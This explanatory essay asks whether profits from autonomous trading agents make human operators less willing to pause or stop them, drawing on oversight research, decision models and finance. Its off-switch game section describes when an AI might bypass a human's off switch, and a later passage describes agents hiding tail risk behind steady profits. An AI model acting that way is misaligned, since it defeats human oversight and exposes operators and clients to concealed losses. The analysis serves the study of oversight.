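# Whether financial gains from autonomous agents make their operators less willing to intervene

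## Operators, autonomous agents and the decision to intervene

An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Some agents earn money for whoever runs them, by trading, selling or doing paid work. The usual safeguard is a person who watches the agent and can stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this kind of oversight as a priority that policymakers, developers and the companies that use agents have come to share. It works only if that person is willing to intervene, and financial gains could weaken that willingness. Someone who has received money from an agent every month may hesitate to interrupt it even when its behaviour is worrying. Much of the evidence on whether and how financial gains cause such hesitation comes from people who oversaw something else, such as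 human traders, older automated systems or a company's best-selling product.

A hypothetical trading firm with nine employees has an agent that trades futures contracts and has brought in about $100,000 a month for fourteen months. One employee reads the agent's logs and can cut it off from the market. One morning, the agent starts buying contracts on a commodity it has never traded. The positions are within its limits and have lost nothing so far, but the reason recorded in the log is a price pattern that the employee cannot find in the data.

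She could write to the developer and let the agent run until Friday, or she could pause it for a week, at a cost of roughly 23,000 dollars if earnings would otherwise have continued as before. Whether a pause is worth that much can be calculated, but what she actually does depends on psychology and on how the firm works. The way to test whether the agent's gains affect her decision is to ask if she would have done the same after reading the same log entry at the end of fourteen months in which the agent had barely covered its costs.

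The case is plausible, though not typical. Some financial firms are looking at agents that devise trading strategies and place orders, with varying degrees of human supervision, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. FINRA, which oversees broker-dealers in the United States, lists agents that act without human validation and approval among the risks in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. Traders believe the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while, according to St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*.

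### Agents, operators and overseers

Lassiter and Bent point out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that the word "agent" has no standard definition in artificial intelligence. They quote OpenAI, which describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which emphasises that a language model directs its own steps and tool use. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds that an agent perceives its environment and acts on it. Tools matter most for the question of stopping, because an agent with direct access to a browser, a file system or a brokerage account can take actions that an ordinary chatbot only describes. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, treats this difference as central to the legal problem.

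Autonomy comes in degrees. At the low end of Perez's scale, a tool proposes an action and a person approves it. Further up, a system handles well-defined subtasks and hands control back when it meets something unexpected. At the top, a system runs continuously unless a person overrides it. The trading agent is near the top. Autonomy is separate from skill, so an agent that loses money every day may need as little approval as one that makes money. A conventional trading algorithm is a borderline case. It sends orders without anyone approving each one, but it follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, and FINRA reserves the term "agent" for systems that can plan and decide without such rules. Past losses from trading algorithms are therefore a close but imperfect analogy for losses from agents.

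The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent, receives what it earns and can stop it. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the agent and who may or may not share in its earnings. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that an organisation has to deliberately assign oversight to someone, who then both monitors the system and intervenes in it. They treat "user" and "overseer" as roles, so one person can fill both. This is common with agents, because many of them ask their user for permission as they work. Mitchell and colleagues observe that these requests blur the line between user and overseer.

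Whether an agent's overseer shares in its profits depends on how the roles are divided. Someone who runs a trading agent alone from home is both operator and overseer, and keeps all its profit. At the nine-person firm, the overseer draws a salary and perhaps a bonus that rises with the year's profits. A bank might give the job to a risk department whose pay doesn't depend on the trading desk's results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar conflict in hiring, where a manager has to watch an automated system for unfairness but is also responsible for getting the best candidates to interview.

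### From a question to a shutdown

Intervention covers everything from asking about an agent's behaviour to ending its operation. The steps differ a great deal in price.

| Intervention | What it would mean at the trading firm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | The overseer asks the developer to explain the new trades | An hour or two of staff time |
| Restricting | She bars the agent from the new market or lowers its limits | Profit on trades it can no longer make |
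| Overriding | She sells the new positions herself | Fees, and the profit if the agent was right |
| Pausing | She halts all trading for a week | About 23,000 dollars in expected earnings |
| Shutting down | She revokes the agent's access for good and the firm closes its positions | All later earnings, and any loss from a hurried sale |

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar range of options for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, overseers must be able to monitor a system, decide against using it, disregard, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar mechanism. The safe state matters for a trading agent because a sudden stop can leave large positions open and unmanaged. Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch", meaning a mechanism that stops an automated system at once, because it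 makes stopping look like a single act with two outcomes. In practice there are hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, and soft stops, which remove its permissions or tools.

The type of intervention an overseer avoids is a clue to her reasons. She may hesitate to shut the agent down out of caution about its open positions, and to pause it because of the lost earnings. Neither reason explains a failure to ask the developer a question, which would have almost no effect on positions or earnings. If overseers of profitable agents also stop asking questions, something other than the cost of an interruption is influencing them.

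### Willingness, ability and need

Willingness to intervene is measured by how strong a warning sign must be before someone who can intervene does so. If an overseer who grades warnings from 1 to 10 used to pause the agent at a 4 and now waits for a 7, her willingness has fallen.

This threshold is the criterion in signal detection theory, the mathematical study of how observers tell a signal from noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an overseer's criterion, or how much evidence of a problem it requires before it rejects the work, from its sensitivity, or how well it can tell sound work from flawed work. The paper's overseers are language models, but the distinction comes from decades of research on human operators. Two people can be equally good at spotting trouble and still require very different amounts of evidence before they act. An overseer may also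 miss a fault because she cannot see it, however ready she is to act.

A high threshold for intervening can be reasonable. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold depends on how common faults are and on the benefit or harm from each possible outcome. A sensible overseer waits for stronger evidence when faults are rarer or false alarms do more harm. Whether the profits raised the threshold of the trading firm's overseer is therefore a separate question from whether they raised it too far.

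The ability to intervene is separate from the willingness to do so. It requires access (the password, and the authority to use it), the skill to understand what the agent is doing, and enough time to act. Sterz and colleagues clearly distinguish the two. They hold that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who meets the other conditions but will not make the effort, or whose interests conflict with the role, is ineffective. Gaube and colleagues instead list willingness as one part of an overseer's capability, alongside authority and skill, and treat the economic cost of intervening separately, under feasibility. That grouping suits an organisation checking whether its oversight will work, but it works less well for studying whether money makes operators reluctant,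 because lacking the password is not reluctance, however much the agent has earned.

Operators can also become less able to intervene, even if they remain willing. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skill and situational understanding they would need to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to agents.

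People fail to stop machines for many reasons unconnected with profit, and it can be hard to tell from outside which reason applies. Perez recounts an accident at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and although some tried to help him, nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Nobody there was earning anything from the escalator. The riders may not have noticed the button, or they may have thought it was someone else's place to press it, and their inaction alone does not show which.

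A good agent requires less intervention, so a fall in the number of interventions does not by itself show that its operator has become less willing to intervene. For example, an overseer might act on 10 of 40 warnings in the agent's first three months, and on 3 of 12 in a three-month period a year later. Interventions have dropped by 70 per cent, but she has acted on a quarter of the warnings in both periods. Even the steady proportion is weak evidence that her threshold has not changed, because the later warnings may be more or less serious than the earlier ones. A sound comparison needs to present the same warning to people who are equally able to respond to it but have different histories of financial gain from their agents.

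### Money and good performance

An agent that earns a lot has usually also performed well, and good performance alone can make an overseer relax. A salaried nurse may come to check a reliable monitoring system less often, though she earns nothing extra when it is right. An agent can also make money without skill, as when it buys shares just before the whole market rises. Attributing an overseer's inaction to the earnings therefore requires evidence that they add to the effect of the agent's record.

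Research on oversight mostly leaves open whether financial gains make operators less willing to intervene. Experimenters commonly vary a system's performance or the explanations it gives, and much more rarely what the overseer earns from it. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which paid online participants made decisions with the help of AI. Bonuses were offered in 52 of them, most often for good performance, usually measured by accuracy. Only a few of the studies varied the bonus to test its effect, and only 12 of the 97 discussed the effect of incentives at all. Even where researchers do vary pay, as in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the bonus may still reward accurate judgements. Such a bonus pays the overseer for judging the system correctly, including recognising when it is wrong, whereas a share of the profits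 pays her for as long as the system keeps earning. The participants in these studies were also judging separate recommendations and had no earning agent to stop, so their behaviour is at best indirect evidence about the trading firm. Article 14 has a similar gap, since it covers what overseers understand, their tendency to rely on the system too much and their means of intervening, but not how they are paid.

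"Money" here means two things. The 1.4 million dollars that the firm has already received is a sunk gain, profit that no later decision can change. The cost of pausing is the earnings the firm would give up during a pause, plus any other costs of stopping. A firm that protects next month's income is responding to the cost of pausing, while one that runs larger risks because last year went well is responding to the sunk gain.

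### Routes from gains to inaction

Gains could lead an operator or overseer to hold back in at least six ways.

- A long profitable record is evidence that the agent is safe, although it may reveal little about a tail loss, a rare loss large enough to outweigh a long run of small gains.
- The more an agent earns, the higher the cost of pausing it.
- People who are ahead may accept more risk, as if their winnings were not fully their own, a tendency that economists call the house money effect.
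- Attention may fade through automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less carefully because it usually works.
- A share in the profits may bias how an overseer reads an ambiguous sign, and outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made, may turn a lucky trade into proof of a sound method.
- Staff who notice a problem may keep quiet because their pay, or that of their colleagues, depends on the agent.

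Even an unbiased overseer would respond to evidence of safety and to the cost of pausing. Attention can fade without any financial gain if the system seldom fails, though profits may persuade everyone that it is not failing. This inattention is hard to classify as a loss of willingness or of ability, because an overseer who no longer opens the logs will never see the warning but could have opened them. Sterz and colleagues say such learned carelessness could be a failure of self-control or a sign that the person's intentions no longer fit the job.

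Gains could also make operators more willing to intervene. With 1.4 million dollars in the bank, the firm can afford an idle week, while the owner of a firm that needs this month's earnings to pay its rent may feel unable to stop. The owner of a profitable business also has more to lose. If one disastrous trade could end an income of 1.2 million dollars a year, a cautious operator might pause the agent sooner than the owner of a marginal business would. Reasoning alone doesn't establish which tendency is stronger, and the answer may differ between a firm's owner and an employee with a yearly bonus.

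### What would count for and against the claim

The clearest support would come from an experiment in which overseers watch the same agent, with the same track record, and have the same power to stop it when they see the same warnings. Some overseers would have received a share of the agent's past profits and others a flat fee. If those with a profit share waited for a stronger warning before intervening, the money would have made them less willing to intervene. If both groups intervened at the same warning level, that would count against the claim. If the profit-sharing group intervened earlier, that would count as evidence that financial gains make operators more willing to intervene.

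If overseers of profitable and unprofitable agents no longer differed in their willingness to intervene once the agents' performance records matched, good performance would explain the difference, not the money. If the difference disappeared when someone promised to make up the earnings lost during a pause, the cost of pausing would explain it, not past gains. That second result would be consistent with the broad claim that profitable agents are harder to stop, but not with the narrower claim that past gains themselves make people reluctant to stop them.

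Real cases are harder to interpret. They support the claim when the person concerned saw the warning, had the power to act, and left evidence, such as an email or testimony, of holding back because of the money. An operator who gives up substantial earnings over a modest warning is evidence against it. Cases of the first kind come to light more often, because a large loss after a profitable run leads to an inquiry into who knew what. An operator who stops a profitable agent in time has no loss to investigate and may never learn whether there would have been one. Inquiries can establish that money kept particular people from acting, but they cannot show how often this happens without a count of the operators who stopped their agents in time.

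## When it is rational to leave a profitable agent running

An operator can reasonably wait for a strong warning before stopping a profitable agent. Judging whether she is too reluctant to intervene therefore requires comparing her threshold with the one she would use if she weighed only the evidence and the money at stake.

### The rule for a single month

Suppose that agents come in two kinds. A safe agent never causes a tail loss. An unsafe agent earns just as much in an ordinary month but has a fixed chance of causing a tail loss. The operator does not know which kind she has. If she looks one month ahead and cares only about average results, she should stop the agent when

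q × p × L > G

Here q is the probability that the agent is unsafe, p is an unsafe agent's monthly chance of a tail loss, L is the size of that loss and G is the month's gain. The left-hand side is the expected loss.

The agent at the hypothetical trading firm earns 100,000 dollars a month. In this example, a tail loss would cost 40 million dollars, and an unsafe agent has a 2 per cent chance of causing one each month. When the firm first switched the agent on, the overseer thought there was a 20 per cent chance it was unsafe. The expected loss was therefore 0.20 × 0.02 × 40 million, or 160,000 dollars a month, which was more than the agent earned. By this rule the firm should not have left the agent running, even though the chance of a tail loss in any one month was only 1 in 250.

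The rule does not include past profit. After two years that profit would total 2.4 million dollars, but it should affect the decision only as evidence about the agent or as a cushion against losses.

If safe and unsafe agents earn the same in ordinary months, an agent's profits are not evidence that it is safe. Two years without a loss are then equally reassuring whether the agent made 2.4 million dollars or barely covered its costs. The operator of the profitable agent should still wait for a somewhat stronger warning before pausing it, but only because pausing would cost her more.

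A financial cushion matters when it changes the consequences of a loss. A firm with reserves of 1 million dollars would fail if it lost 2 million, but could survive the same loss after a profitable year. If bankruptcy would cause further harm, such as the end of a sound business, the firm can reasonably take more risk once it has the extra money. Unlike the house money effect, this reason for taking risk depends on which losses the firm can survive. A cushion of 2.4 million dollars makes little difference against a loss of 40 million.

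### What a clean record teaches

Each month without a tail loss should lower the overseer's suspicion a little. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that the agent is unsafe after n clean months:

q(n) = q × (1 − p)ⁿ ÷ [q × (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − q)]

The fall is slow because an unsafe agent usually has a clean record too. An agent with a 2 per cent chance of disaster each month has about a 62 per cent chance of going 24 months without one.

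| Clean months | Probability that the agent is unsafe | Expected loss next month (dollars) | Share of an operator who bears a quarter (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| 14 | 15.9% | 126,800 | 31,700 |
| 24 | 13.3% | 106,700 | 26,700 |
| 28 | 12.4% | 99,500 | 24,900 |
| 60 | 6.9% | 55,400 | 13,800 |

Under the one-month rule, stopping the agent is still the right choice after two clean years. Leaving it running becomes the better choice at about month 28, when the expected loss drops below the $100,000 that the agent earns.

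A new warning has the opposite effect. After fourteen months, the firm's overseer found a log entry that she could not match to the data. If an unsafe agent is three times as likely as a safe one to produce such an entry, her estimate of the probability that the agent is unsafe should rise from 15.9 to 36.1 per cent, and the expected loss to about 289,000 dollars. After five clean years, she would have reason to stop the agent only for a sign that an unsafe agent is nearly twice as likely as a safe one to produce, and could leave it running after weaker signs. It would then be rational for her to be less willing to intervene than before, but the clean record could not justify waiting for a sign that an unsafe agent is ten times as likely to produce.

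The one-month rule leaves out later profits, which matter for some operators. Suppose the firm could never restart the agent after stopping it, and would otherwise run it unchanged until its first tail loss. If the firm expected to need the agent for more than about five years, it would do better on average to leave the agent running from the start, because a safe agent would keep earning money throughout. However, the firm would be risking 40 million dollars to find out whether the agent was safe, and there is usually a cheaper way to do that.

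### A short pause to inspect

A week's pause costs the firm about 23,000 dollars. Suppose for now that the developer can use that week to find out for certain whether the agent is unsafe. At the initial suspicion of 20 per cent, leaving the agent on for a month loses 60,000 dollars on average, and shutting it down earns nothing. Pausing to inspect the agent and restarting it only if it is safe earns 57,000 dollars on average, which is 80 per cent of 100,000 dollars minus the 23,000 for the pause.

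Pausing the agent to inspect it remains the best choice long after the rule no longer requires a shutdown. At month 28, leaving the agent on is worth about 500 dollars a month, and pausing to inspect it is worth more than 64,000. Skipping the inspection makes sense only once suspicion falls below 3.3 per cent, which takes 99 clean months. These figures understate the case for inspecting, because the firm would benefit from what it learned for longer than a month.

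Real inspections miss some unsafe agents. If the developer's check caught only half of them, and the firm saw a 20 per cent chance that its agent was unsafe, the firm would lose about 13,000 dollars over the first month by inspecting and restarting the agent, and would do better to keep it off. After two years without problems, the same check would pay for itself. Reluctance to shut down a profitable agent is therefore much easier to defend than reluctance to pause it for a week.

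### When others bear the loss

All of this assumes that the operator pays for the whole disaster. Suppose instead that the firm's owners have 10 million dollars in the business and that clients and lenders would bear the other 30 million. The owners' share of the expected loss starts at 40,000 dollars a month, well below the gain, and shrinks with every month that passes without a disaster. Owners who count only their own losses would stop the agent only if new evidence raised the probability that it is unsafe above 50 per cent, whereas an operator who bears the whole loss should stop at 12.5 per cent.

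The strange log entry would not give these owners enough reason to intervene. At a probability of 36.1 per cent, their expected loss is about 72,000 dollars. Even at the start, a week's inspection would cost them slightly more than it saved them in the first month. Liability rules can make an operator bear more of the loss, which would bring the two thresholds closer together.

To an outsider, people at such a firm would seem to be ignoring a warning about a profitable agent, even if none of them were biased or inattentive. Timing helps distinguish this explanation from an effect of past gains. Owners who can pass on their losses are unwilling to stop the agent even on the first day, before it has earned anything. If anything, profits kept in the business should make them slightly more cautious, because they then have more of their own money to lose.

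### Steady gains and hidden tail risk

The worked example assumes that the overseer knows the size and probability of the tail loss. In practice she would have to estimate them, and a profitable record is a poor guide. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated that an observer needs 475 years of data to estimate an annual probability of 5 per cent to within two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

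Lo also invented a hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, and applied its strategy to actual market prices from 1992 to 1999. It returned 2,721 per cent over the eight years, against 367 per cent for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and lost money in only 6 of 96 months. The strategy required no insight into markets. Every month the fund sold put options, contracts that pay the buyer if the index falls below a set level, here about 7 per cent below the current one. The seller collects a fee and usually pays nothing, but owes a great deal when the market falls sharply. The fund lost 18.3 per cent in August 1998 and 16.2 per cent in September, then made 27 per cent in October and finished the year up 87 per cent, so the annual return hid the losses.

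Reading the trades may not help. Lo describes a second imaginary fund that creates the same exposure without selling any options, by trading the underlying shares as their price moves. A casual reader of its positions in one company would see it buying when the price drops and selling when it rises. Across 500 companies, the pattern would be very hard to recognise as one large bet against a crash. The overseer at the trading firm faces a similar difficulty, because she reads an agent's log entry by entry.

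Foster and Young (2007) show in *The Hedge Fund Game* that anyone can manufacture such a record. Their fictional manager, Oz, raises 100 million dollars and sells about 111 contracts, each paying 1 million dollars if an event with a 10 per cent probability happens by the end of the year. He puts the money he raised and the proceeds from the contracts into Treasury bills. Nine times out of ten the event does not happen and the fund earns more than 15 per cent. Otherwise it loses nearly everything. If he repeats this each year, Oz has a 59 per cent chance of going five years without a crash, and his expected fees over that period, allowing for the chance of a crash, exceed 19 million dollars.

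The general theorem is that an unskilled manager can imitate any run of returns above a benchmark, with a probability of one divided by the run's total growth relative to that benchmark. Beating the benchmark by 10 per cent a year for five years multiplies money by 1.61 relative to it. An unskilled manager can do this with a probability of 1/1.61, or 62 per cent, because a fair bet that pays 1.61 times the stake must win 62 per cent of the time. The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using their returns alone.

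Statistical tests of skill that are harder to fool also require higher returns to pass. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) describes a fund that hides large losses in the tail and shows that the standard test gives false confidence in it. The paper proposes an alternative based on Markov's inequality. After adjustment for the market, a fund with no skill has an expected final value no higher than its starting value, so its chance of growing twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. To pass the basic test at the usual 5 per cent level, a fund must therefore grow twentyfold. A refined version, which considers the fund at several levels of borrowing, requires less growth. Berkshire Hathaway's shares, known for decades of high returns, easily pass the refined test when considered alone, with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 that luck would do as well. If an investor picked Berkshire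 because it was the best of 500 shares, that probability rises to nearly 1 in 2.

The same correction applies to an operator who tries many agents and keeps the highest earner. Lo calculated that the best of 30 funds with no skill has, on average, a Sharpe ratio of 2.04. This ratio measures return above the safe rate per unit of risk. Capital Decimation Partners had a ratio of 1.94.

High profits can even be a bad sign. Kelly and Jiang found that hedge funds that lost value when the risk of extreme market falls was high earned nearly 6 per cent a year more than funds that hedged against that risk. They interpret part of hedge fund returns as payment for selling insurance against disaster. If unsafe agents also earn more in ordinary months, an unusually profitable record should reassure an overseer less than the table suggests. A record from a calm period should also be less reassuring, because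 24 months without a crash can't show whether an agent would lose heavily in one.

Hedge funds are an imperfect analogy, because Oz means to deceive his investors and an agent might not mean to deceive anyone. But Foster and Young's theorem does not depend on intent, and an agent that its developer has tuned for steady monthly profit could arrive at a similar strategy. Unlike a hedge fund's investors, who often cannot see the fund's strategy, a firm can run its own agent through a simulated crash during a pause and see what it does.

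### Off-switch games and the human's motives

So far the agent has simply let the operator stop it. Game theorists have asked when a machine would have reason to do so, and their models need some assumption about why the human presses the switch. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse, a robot is uncertain how much its planned action is worth to a human, and wants to maximise that worth, U. It can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off for a payoff of zero, or wait and let the human decide. Its gain from waiting is

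Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E means the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. A rational human allows it when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The robot then never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks that either case is possible.

With the trading firm's figures, a month's operation is worth 100,000 dollars if the agent is safe, which has a probability of 80 per cent, and minus 700,000 if it is not. If the agent acts at once, the average value is minus 60,000, and if it turns itself off, the value is zero. If it waits for a human who knows whether it is safe and switches it off if it is not, the average value is 80,000. This treats the human's review as a free and perfect inspection. If she never presses the switch, waiting is worth the same as acting at once, so the switch adds no value.

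Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" human who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. They find that the robot has less reason to wait for her decision as her errors grow and as it becomes more certain. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also starts from the premise that a robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a human of limited rationality leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

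None of these errors resembles a reluctance to give up income. Random noise makes the human stop good actions as well as allow bad ones, whereas an overseer with a financial reason to hold back would err mainly by allowing bad ones. The game also treats the human's own utility as the standard of what is good. An operator who bore only a tenth of the loss might expect to gain $100,000 and lose $80,000 each month from an agent she knew to be unsafe. She would rationally leave it on, and a robot devoted to her interests would have no reason to object. The original game is also played only once, so past gains cannot influence the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves a repeated version to future work.

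*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a long series of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask the human, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee the agent. She can change what happens only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. The trading firm's overseer has more power because she can cut the agent off at any time.

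In the version that Overman and Bayati test, the human and the agent share one reward, which falls when an unsafe action goes ahead or when either of them spends effort asking or overseeing. The basic reward includes no earnings from the agent's work, so the human is motivated only by safety and saving effort, and less oversight is a sign of success if the unsafe actions stop. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, both players intervened about half the time at first and 28 per cent of the time by the end, with no violations. A second test used realistic tasks, such as granting guests access to a smart lock, and its reward included a payoff for the work. In the smart-lock task, full success earned 30 points and halting earned only 6. A language model played the human, so neither test measured how people behave.

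Adding earnings to the reward in the lava grid would change the result considerably. The penalty there is 50 points for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Counting only the current step, oversight that reliably prevents a violation is worthwhile whenever the chance of one exceeds 0.4 per cent. If every check also meant giving up 5 points of income, that chance would have to exceed 10.4 per cent. Overman and Bayati prove that when each player's reward differs from the shared one by at most κ, an agent that benefits from acting alone can reduce the human's value by no more than 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the future. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 400 times κ, which offers little protection if the operator's private income is large.

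### Monitoring less in good times

*Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) offers a closer economic model of how people decide whether to investigate. An investor sees a firm's financial report and can then refuse to invest, pay to investigate, or invest without investigating. According to the paper, the model also fits an investor deciding whether to keep or dismiss a current manager, which is closer to the position of an agent's operator.

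Investigating is worthwhile at middling levels of confidence that a firm is good. If a good firm yields an expected gain of N₁, a bad one an expected loss of N₂, and an investigation costs m, the investor should investigate when the probability that the firm is good lies between m/N₁ and 1 − m/N₂, provided m is not too high. With the trading firm's figures, the range is 23 to 96.7 per cent. Above that range a rational investor stops checking, which matches the earlier result that inspection is no longer worth its cost when suspicion falls below 3.3 per cent.

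A bad firm's manager can respond by falsifying the report, at some cost, to get money without an investigation. Falsification is pointless when investors check every firm, or when they are so optimistic that they fund even firms with bad reports. Managers gain most from it in good but not exceptional times, when a good report is enough to avoid scrutiny. Investors' beliefs also lag behind events, so at the end of a boom they still rely on good reports after the number of bad firms has risen. As a result, a surprising amount of fraud comes to light in the bust.

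According to Povel and colleagues, cheaper investigation can give bad firms more reason to falsify good reports if investors mainly investigate firms with bad ones. An operator who inspects an agent only after a losing month has a related problem, even if nobody falsifies anything. An agent with a hidden risk of a rare, large loss has very few losing months, so the operator will seldom inspect it.

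*Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* (Wang, Winton and Yu, 2010) supports the pattern. It found that among American companies that filed to go public between 1995 and 2005, fraud became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less likely when optimism was extreme. In the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013), Winton says that many companies went public without any revenue in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and investors were so optimistic that there was no reason to falsify the accounts. Telecoms investors were also optimistic but still wanted to see accounts, and regulators found several major frauds in that industry.

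This is indirect evidence about the overseer of a profitable agent, because the investors were choosing what to fund and were optimistic about a whole industry, not responding to profits they had already received. Wang and colleagues also attribute the pattern to both investors' monitoring and executives' short-term pay, so reduced scrutiny explains only part of it.

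## How past gains change risk-taking and the judgement of risk

Many people find it hard to treat past profit as a rational operator would. Being ahead may make an overseer more willing to accept a danger she recognises, or a run of good results may lead her to underestimate the danger. Evidence on the first effect comes mainly from gamblers and investors, while evidence on the second comes largely from people evaluating someone else's decisions.

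### Betting while ahead

The house money effect takes its name from casino gambling. Thaler and Johnson (1990) studied it in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*. In one problem, people who had just won 30 dollars could stop or toss a coin to win or lose 9 dollars. About 70 per cent chose to toss the coin, compared with 40 per cent of people who were offered the same toss after losing 30 dollars.

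Losses did not always make people cautious. About 60 per cent of people who were 30 dollars down chose a one-in-three chance of winning it all back over a certain 10 dollars. Thaler and Johnson call this the break-even effect, in which a bet becomes especially attractive if it could wipe out an earlier loss.

The result for winners is hard to explain with prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, because the simple form of the theory predicts that winners will refuse the coin toss. In that theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, each further dollar of gain adds a little less value than the one before, and a loss hurts roughly twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Someone who adds the 30 dollars to the coin toss is choosing between a certain 30 dollars and an even chance of 39 or 21, and should prefer the certain 30 because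 the extra 9 dollars would add less value than losing 9 would take away. Someone who ignores the 30 dollars faces an even chance of gaining or losing 9, and should refuse because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please.

Thaler and Johnson's solution was a rule, quasi-hedonic editing, for how people edit a problem before they evaluate it. A winner counts any further gain separately and enjoys it in full, but subtracts a loss from her earlier winnings, so the loss feels like a smaller win. The difference can be calculated using the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, where a gain of x dollars is worth x to the power 0.88 and a loss of the same size hurts 2.25 times as much.

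| How a winner frames the choice | Value of stopping | Value of tossing | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| She adds the 30 dollars to every outcome | 19.95 | 19.85 | Stop |
| She ignores the 30 dollars | 0 | −4.32 | Stop |
| She counts a gain separately and subtracts a loss from the 30 dollars | 19.95 | 20.72 | Toss |

The rule protects a winner's feelings only while the possible loss is smaller than her winnings. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, use a simple model in which the value of the next result, X, depends on past gains, Z:

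v = X if X ≥ −Z, and v = λ(X + Z) − Z if X < −Z

Here λ measures how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. If λ is 2.25, a loss of 1 million dollars would feel like 2.25 million to a trading firm with no past profits, but like 1 million to the hypothetical firm whose agent has already earned 1.4 million. A tail loss of 40 million would feel like 90 million to the first firm and about 88 million to the second. If the model is right, past profits make a firm much more tolerant of ordinary losses but barely more tolerant of a disaster it has considered.

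It is doubtful that people edit gambles in this way. *Why are gainers more risk seeking* (Peng, Miao and Xiao, 2013) reports an experiment in which 380 male undergraduates each saw one of four wordings of the same choice. About half of those who were told only that they had won 100 yuan, and asked if they would bet again, said yes. Most refused when the wording spelled out the gains and losses as the editing rule arranges them. In a separate study, 87.5 per cent of the postgraduates who imagined losing the second bet said they would be unhappy, although the loss would only have returned them to where they started.

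Peng and colleagues suggest instead that people keep winnings in a separate mental account, where a loss hurts less. In their best test, students imagined that they had won 100 yuan, had another 100 from their allowance, and had to set aside 100 for their mother's birthday present. When the money left over was "gambling earnings", 46.3 per cent would bet it, compared with 31.6 per cent when it was "allowance". Everyone imagined the same win and the same amount of money, so a good mood or a feeling of luck cannot explain the difference.

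These were imaginary bets by young men, but the result suggests that a firm operating an agent might risk money it calls "the agent's winnings" more readily than the same sum listed as working capital.

### Windfalls and winnings

Unexpected or unearned money has a much weaker effect on risk-taking and spending in realistic settings than in questionnaires. *The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending* (2025) combines 36 studies of what people do with such money. Where researchers measured an amount, such as the size of a bet, the average effect was 0.37 standard deviations, so a typical person with such money spent or risked more than about 64 per cent of the people without it. The effect was 0.51 in questionnaires, 0.43 in laboratories and 0.17 in field experiments, where it was not statistically significant.

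The estimated effect was 0.64 in studies published before 2009 and 0.18 in those published after 2020. Journals tend to favour striking results over null ones, and correcting for this reduced the overall estimate to about 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Stopping an agent, however, is a yes-or-no decision, and the results for such decisions were more robust. People with unearned money were about 1.3 times as likely to choose the risky or expensive option, and correcting for unpublished studies hardly changed that figure. The ratio was 1.14 in laboratory experiments, and there were no field experiments of this kind. The review combines shopping with gambling and leaves out decisions by firms, so its averages are a rough guide to how someone running a trading agent would behave.

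A broad definition of house money covers both windfalls, such as a gift from an experimenter, and profits earned by taking risks, such as an agent's. People may treat the two differently. In *An Experimental Examination of the House Money Effect in a Multi-Period Setting* (2003), by Ackert, Charupat and colleagues, groups of eight students bid for shares that would pay either 40 dollars or nothing, with equal probability. The opening price averaged 17.10 dollars when each student began with a gift of 60 dollars. A gift of 75 dollars raised it to 20.37, slightly more than the shares' average payout of 20 dollars. But money that the students gained during trading had no consistent effect on later prices.

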